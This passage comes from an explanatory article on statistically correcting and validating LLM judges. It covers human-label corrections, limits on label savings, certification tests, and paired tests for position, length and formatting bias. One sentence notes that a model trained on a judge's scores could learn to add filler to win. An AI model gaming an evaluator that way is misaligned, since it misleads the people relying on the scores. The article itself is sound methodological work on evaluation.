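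To find out how much the judge helped, we can compare standard errors. The variance of the corrected rate is the variance of the judge's labels divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the human–judge gaps divided by 200:

0.24/10,000 + 0.0575/200 = 0.00031

The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 1.8 percentage points. If people passed 108 of the 200 answers, their labels alone would give a pass rate of 54 per cent with a standard error of 3.5 points. With the judge, 200 human labels were therefore about as informative as 800 would be without it.

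The two corrections give different results when the share of good answers changes. Suppose a developer labels a sample in which 80 per cent of the answers are good, then uses a judge with Haiku's error rates on a set where only 55.4 per cent are. In the labelled sample, the judge's pass rate is only 2 points too high, because there are few bad answers for it to accept. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 2 points from the judge's 60 per cent pass rate on the second set and report 58 per cent. Rogan–Gladen would still give 55.4 per cent, as long as the judge's two error rates hadn't changed.

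But Rogan–Gladen is less precise when both samples come from the same mix. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples its estimates vary more than those of prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also tested a tuned version of the latter:

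estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is lower for a worse judge, so a bad judge does little harm if there is enough data to choose λ well.

Chen and colleagues tried the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. The methods had access to a random tenth of the human choices. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average widths of the 90 per cent intervals for the win rate were:

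| Method | Average width of interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide that they were almost useless for a win rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1. Using the judges without correction was worse, because the intervals for several combinations of judge and models never contained the true win rate.

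However, the tuned method may not have gained anything from the judges either. A simple 90 per cent interval from the 41 to 49 human choices alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the tuned method's. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and on one pair of models both were only a little better than chance at predicting which answer people preferred.

### How many labels a judge can save

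The saving depends on how well the judge's labels correlate with the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass/fail labels, no unbiased method of this kind can do better than tuned prediction-powered inference. Even with unlimited judge labels, it multiplies the value of each human label by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between judge and human labels. A correlation of 0.7 makes each human label worth about two.

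Percentage agreement is a poor guide to this saving. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and three judges each make ten mistakes when marking its answers. They all have 90 per cent agreement with the correct marks, but their usefulness differs:

| The judge's ten mistakes | ρ² | Value of one human label |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 10 wrong answers | undefined, as it passes everything | 1.0 |
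| Accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct ones | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Rejects 10 correct answers | 0.44 | 1.8 |

None of these judges doubles the value of a label. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge's agreement with the correct marks is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the model's own score, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can replace no more than half of the human labels. This limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so better judges won't remove it if the models they evaluate improve just as much.

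In the experiments, the saving on multiple-choice questions stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench it was below two for every model. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of pass/fail marks helped somewhat, but it didn't raise the saving above two for models stronger than the judge.

The limit does not apply when marking an answer is much easier than producing it. In the example with 200 human labels, the judge was wrong about 6 per cent of the answers while the chatbot failed on about 45 per cent, and the saving was a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues give a more general bound for this case. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the saving can reach a factor of four, and if it makes a quarter as many, a factor of eight.

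Skipping the correction can reverse the ranking of models that are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets those 80 and 5 others right, for a true score of 85, and another gets the 80 and 15 others right, for a true score of 95. If the judge's answers serve as the key, the first model scores 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and the second scores 85, because it shares only 5.

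### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

A developer may need to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit, rather than estimate the rate itself. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 25 per cent, and in a sample of 100 human-labelled answers, 25 of them failures, the judge flags 90 per cent of the failures and 10 per cent of the good answers. A model exactly at the limit would lead the judge to flag this share:

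0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30

The developer then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With 10,000 judge labels and a 5 per cent risk of certifying a model at the limit, the margin is 5 points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25 per cent of its answers. That corresponds to a true failure rate of about 18.8 per cent. The cut-off would be about 17.9 per cent with the 100 human labels alone, so adding the judge's labels helps very little.

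Nearly all of the margin comes from estimating the judge's error rates on so few answers. If the developer knew these rates exactly, a model could pass with a true failure rate of up to 24.1 per cent. The developer can close this gap with more human labels but not with more judge labels. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, Feng and colleagues found that their test beat using human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, but it never matched a test with known error rates.

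They also warn against choosing the judge on the same labels that calibrate it. If a developer tries ten prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with those labels, some of its apparent accuracy will be luck, and too many bad models will pass the test.

### Choosing which items to label

All these corrections assume that the human-labelled items are a random sample of the work, although experts may seem more useful on difficult cases. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) proposes sending experts the items on which the judge is uncertain because it lacks information, rather than because people disagree. On ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with many human labels, this removed nearly twice as much error as choosing the items with the most total uncertainty. But a much simpler rule, labelling the items with the fewest labels first, worked just as well.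 Uncertainty from lack of information was about the same for every item, so the data could not really test the method's estimate of it.

Choosing items in this way can bias a correction that ignores how they were chosen. Suppose a fifth of the answers are difficult, and the judge scores difficult answers 10 points too high and easy ones 2 points too high. The average score should then be lowered by 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. But if half of the labelled answers are difficult, the unweighted average gap between the judge's scores and the labels is 6 points. The developer can avoid this error by recording each answer's probability of being selected and weighting its label by the inverse of that probability. The problem is harder when nobody controlled the selection. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine human and AI ratings in such cases.

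### The human standard stays where it was

Even random human errors can bias these corrections when the labels are pass or fail. Suppose 80 per cent of answers deserve a pass, and people mislabel a random tenth of the good answers and of the bad ones. They will pass 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. A perfect judge would pass 80 per cent, but Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference would both adjust that figure to 74, because they treat the human labels as the truth. Collecting more labels would reduce the margin of error around 74 per cent without bringing the estimate closer to 80.

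Models that estimate a hidden label can remove random errors of this kind if the raters' errors are independent. Adjusting for severity can remove differences between raters. But when the raters share a bias, both methods treat it as part of the correct label or the true quality. Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference adjust the judge's average to match what the human raters would have given, including their shared errors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in *Noisy but Valid* that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate.

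## Tests that do not depend on expert labels

Experts may disagree about whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 5, but they can agree that its score shouldn't depend on whether the judge read it first or second. An experimenter can often make two items and check whether their scores compare as they should, even when nobody knows the correct score of either. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, because there is little labelled data for checking the models' answers directly.

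An experimenter can also create an item of known quality, or wait for an outcome, such as whether a program works. Human markers don't set the standard in any of these tests, so a bias they share with the judge can't hide the judge's bias.

### Answers built to a known quality

The science test on which Claude Haiku 4.5 was lenient used answers of this kind. Zhu gave each of 15 questions a checklist of ten claims and paired every claim with a distractor, a sentence on the same subtopic with different content. Each of the 210 answers contained a random selection of its question's claims. A distractor replaced a missing claim 65 per cent of the time, and otherwise nothing replaced it. The distractors resembled the claims in length and topic, so a judge could not use either to tell them apart.

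One constructed answer explained how a refrigerator works and included a distractor that had heat flowing the wrong way. The judge correctly gave no credit for the distractor. But it did give credit for saying that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, although the answer mentioned only expansion. A generous teacher might also have inferred the valve, so knowing what an answer was constructed to contain does not settle how much a marker should infer from it.

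Of the judge's 85 errors, 84 favoured the answer. The errors fell on 34 of the 130 checklist lines, whereas errors scattered at random would have affected about 60. The five worst lines accounted for 25 of the errors. Each line applied to about 14 answers, so the judge was wrong about a third of the time on those five. A developer could rewrite them and test the new wording on fresh answers, which would also show how much of their high error rate was due to chance.

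Artificial answers may be easier or harder to judge than real ones. Zhu had to make the test harder because models from the same family had judged an earlier version almost perfectly. The judge's false accept rate of 10.4 per cent therefore depends on how Zhu built the answers and doesn't estimate the error rate on pupils' own writing. Zhu expects realistic marking to produce more errors, because these answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word. The judge also failed to return usable verdicts for 30 answers, and counting all of those verdicts as wrong would raise its overall error rate from 4.7 to 18.3 per cent.

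### Changes that should not matter

A developer can avoid artificial answers by using real ones and changing only how they are presented to the judge. The simplest change is to swap the order of two answers. Norman and colleagues did this and found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly consistent but biased by position. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, choosing the first answer at a rate only 0.2 percentage points away from 50%.

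Average position bias can hide some effects of order. If a judge favours the first answer in ten pairs and the second answer in ten others, its average bias is zero, but swapping the order changes 20 verdicts. Developers should also report the *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. A flip rate measured on easy pairs may not hold for difficult ones. Among the 16 judges for which Norman and colleagues measured it, the median was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs labelled for correctness. Llama 3.3 70B went from 8 to 25 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set.

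The order of the questions matters too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed their questionnaire, four models became significantly less likely to call comments hateful, and these were the four that scored lowest on a general index of capability. The largest change was 0.61 logits, for GPT-OSS 120B. That would move its severity from −0.76 to about −0.15, so most of its apparent difference from the human scale depended on the order of the questions. People might also answer differently in reverse order, but the study did not test this.

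Developers often put a few marked examples in a judge's prompt, and these can change its strictness. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. They kept 200 answers from each of two datasets exactly the same and changed only the four examples in the prompt. The judge accepted the following shares:

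| Examples marked "accept" | NExT-QA answers accepted | MSVD-QA answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets of examples) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Showing the judge three accepted examples raised its acceptance rate by 17 to 31 points, but showing it three rejected ones hardly changed the rate. The rise is clear without human labels because the judge assessed the same answers each time. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so the rejected examples had to overcome that tendency. This explanation fits the results poorly, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did.

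The one-directional pattern also needs replication. Only one set of examples had three acceptances, and it contained a different mix of question types from the others. The study used a single small judge and did not test four rejections.

Balancing the examples corrected the judge's acceptance rate but not its individual verdicts. With one balanced set, the judge accepted NExT-QA answers at a rate only one point below the human rate, yet it disagreed with the human consensus on 82 of the 200 answers. The rates were close because the 40 answers it wrongly accepted nearly offset the 42 it wrongly rejected.

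### Why two tests of length disagree

Studies of whether judges favour long answers have found very different results. Norman and colleagues report a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yang and colleagues report about 0.13 for MiniMax models and 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The choice of judges can't explain the difference, because MiniMax M2.7 was in both studies and had a bias of only 0.0004 in Norman and colleagues' study.

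Norman and colleagues took existing pairs of answers and correlated the difference in length with the verdict. Yang and colleagues instead added a fixed, harmless string of text to answers and measured how this affected the verdicts, though they don't give the exact formula they used.

Another padding test makes the comparison easier. Soumik (2026), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges* but unrelated to the Rasch analysis of school writing, used 50 answers and versions about 2.8 times as long that were meant to add no new facts. The bias was the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Norman and colleagues had tested all five of the same judges:

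| Judge | Correlation with natural length differences | Preference for padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a padding score can be as high as 0.14, so the last two judges may have no preference. The first two clearly have a preference, which the correlations did not show.

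Padding tests make length the main difference between two answers, so even a slight preference for longer answers can decide the verdict. A judge that adds 0.2 points to the longer answer will always choose it if the two are otherwise equal. If their quality differs by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same judge will choose the longer answer only 54 per cent of the time, and the correlation between length and verdict will be about 0.08 at most.

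That is still well above 0.011, so dilution probably isn't the whole explanation. Answers that naturally differ in length also differ in content. If the longer answers in a collection are slightly worse, a judge's preference for length can cancel out the effect of quality and leave the correlation close to zero.

Natural differences between outputs can also make a bias look larger than it is. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that the longer of two summaries won about 74 per cent of decided comparisons, with a correlation of 0.25 between length and preference. After the summaries were rewritten to nearly equal lengths, the figures fell to 57 per cent and 0.16. Some of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

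A correlation below 0.011 therefore doesn't show that padding has no effect, and a padding score of 0.13 doesn't measure how often long answers win unfairly in ordinary use. The padding test matters more when a developer trains a model on the judge's scores, because the model could learn to add filler.

### When an edit changes the quality

A paired test is valid only if the experimenter is right about how the edit should affect the score. Soumik found that four of the five judges strongly preferred answers formatted with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. But formatting can make an answer easier to read, so two people also compared 30 of the pairs. On average they chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 97 per cent for the four judges and 53 per cent for GPT-4o, the fifth judge.

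This check is evidence that the most extreme judges are biased. With only 30 pairs, though, the human figure has a margin of error of about 18 points, so a judge at 73 per cent may not differ from people. The check also reintroduces human opinion, although on a much narrower question than what score an answer deserves. If people overvalue formatting too, the comparison will understate the judges' bias.

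When altering an answer changes a judge's verdict, the direction of the change can sometimes show that the judge is at fault, without more human ratings. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) put typing errors into more than a quarter of the words in 3,822 answers. The judges had to say which of two named people each answer supported, if either. Llama 3.1 8B changed from "neither" to one of the people 240 times and from a person to "neither" only twice. No human checked that the misspelled answers kept their meaning, and some of the misspelled words were names. But if the errors had made the answers less clear, a careful judge should have chosen "neither" more often. GPT-5.4 was far more stable, with 30 changes in one direction and 24 in the other.

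How a score should change also depends on the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. They compared two systems that generate tests automatically. According to a panel of GPT-5.2 verdicts, only 57 per cent of one system's potential test cases and 61 per cent of the other's were valid. A developer who used such tests without checking them would mistake many faults in the tests for faults in the judge.

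### Biases that nobody thought of

Tests of order, length and formatting won't reveal a judge's bias towards British spelling. Ludwick and Hsiao tried to widen the search by having Claude Opus 5 read a judge's scoring instructions and propose tests for it. For five criteria, this produced 108 distinct kinds of test that suited the criterion, compared with seven from a fixed library. The new tests found faults in judges of professionalism and toxicity, where the library had found none.

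They also checked whether judges that passed more tests were better at detecting unfaithful summaries in a human-labelled collection. Across 11 judges, the rank correlation was 0.85 for the generated tests and 0.10 for the library. The library's low correlation may be partly noise, because it had only 55 valid tests of faithfulness, compared with 165 generated ones. The comparison covers only faithfulness, and tests generated by a language model may miss biases that the model shares with the judges.

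Even biased expert labels can help a developer decide which features to test. The developer can look for features that predict the gap between the judge's scores and the experts', then edit each one separately to see whether the judge's score changes. Features that the judge and the experts overvalue equally will go unnoticed unless someone thinks of them independently.

Passing these tests doesn't make a judge accurate either. A judge that gives every answer 3 out of 5 will pass any test in which the score should stay the same, so developers also need edits that should change the score. Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40 per cent of their length, and the five judges preferred the complete version 88 to 100 per cent of the time. A judge that favoured longer answers would also pass that test, but it would fail the padding test. Neither test measures whether a judge recognises an original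 argument or a false premise.

### Outcomes that settle the matter

For some work, an outcome eventually provides the correct verdict. A computer can run a program against tests or check a formal proof, and time settles a forecast. A developer can use such work to validate a judge in four steps:

1. Collect programs, some of which work and some of which don't.
2. Have the judge assess them without running them or seeing any test results.
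3. Run the programs and calculate how often the judge accepted faulty ones and rejected working ones.
4. Compare these error rates between programs with and without a feature that may bias the judge.

Suppose the judge accepts 30 per cent of a set of faulty programs when the explanation is confident and 10 per cent when it is cautious. Confidence then raises its false accept rate by 20 points, even if human reviewers would have made the same mistake. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when it is shorter. If the outcome determines which answer is better, this measure doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

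These outcomes also have limits. A program can pass its tests and still contain a fault they don't cover. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended.

Forecasts are noisier. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70 per cent while another says 50. The first forecast is better, but it will look worse whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30 per cent of the time. This error doesn't depend on how well either forecaster writes, and it averages out over many separate events. The comparison of AI ratings of lessons with pupils' learning gains, described earlier, used a similarly noisy outcome.

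Most developers need judges for work that has no such check. To apply the result there, they have to assume that the judge works in much the same way on both kinds of work, and it may not. A model judging a mathematics answer can solve the problem itself and compare the results. An essay has no solution to compare, so the judge may rely more on tone and length. Finding no bias in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the judge will be unbiased on essays. A bias found in mathematics is more informative, because it appeared even though the judge could have worked out the answer.

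The results of Norman and colleagues give some reason for caution, because a developer could not have used the ranking of their 21 judges on either MT-Bench or JudgeBench to reliably predict the ranking on the other. MT-Bench labels record which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. The published kappas on the two benchmarks have a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Some of this instability is noise, because the judges' kappas were close together on MT-Bench, ranging from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

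Developers can partly test the assumption that a bias has a similar effect in fields without outcomes by measuring it in several fields that have them. If confident wording raises false accepts by 2 points for programs and 20 points for forecasts, developers have no good basis for estimating its effect on essays. If the effect is similar in every field tested, a similar effect on essays is more plausible, but nobody can confirm it because essays have no outcome to check against.
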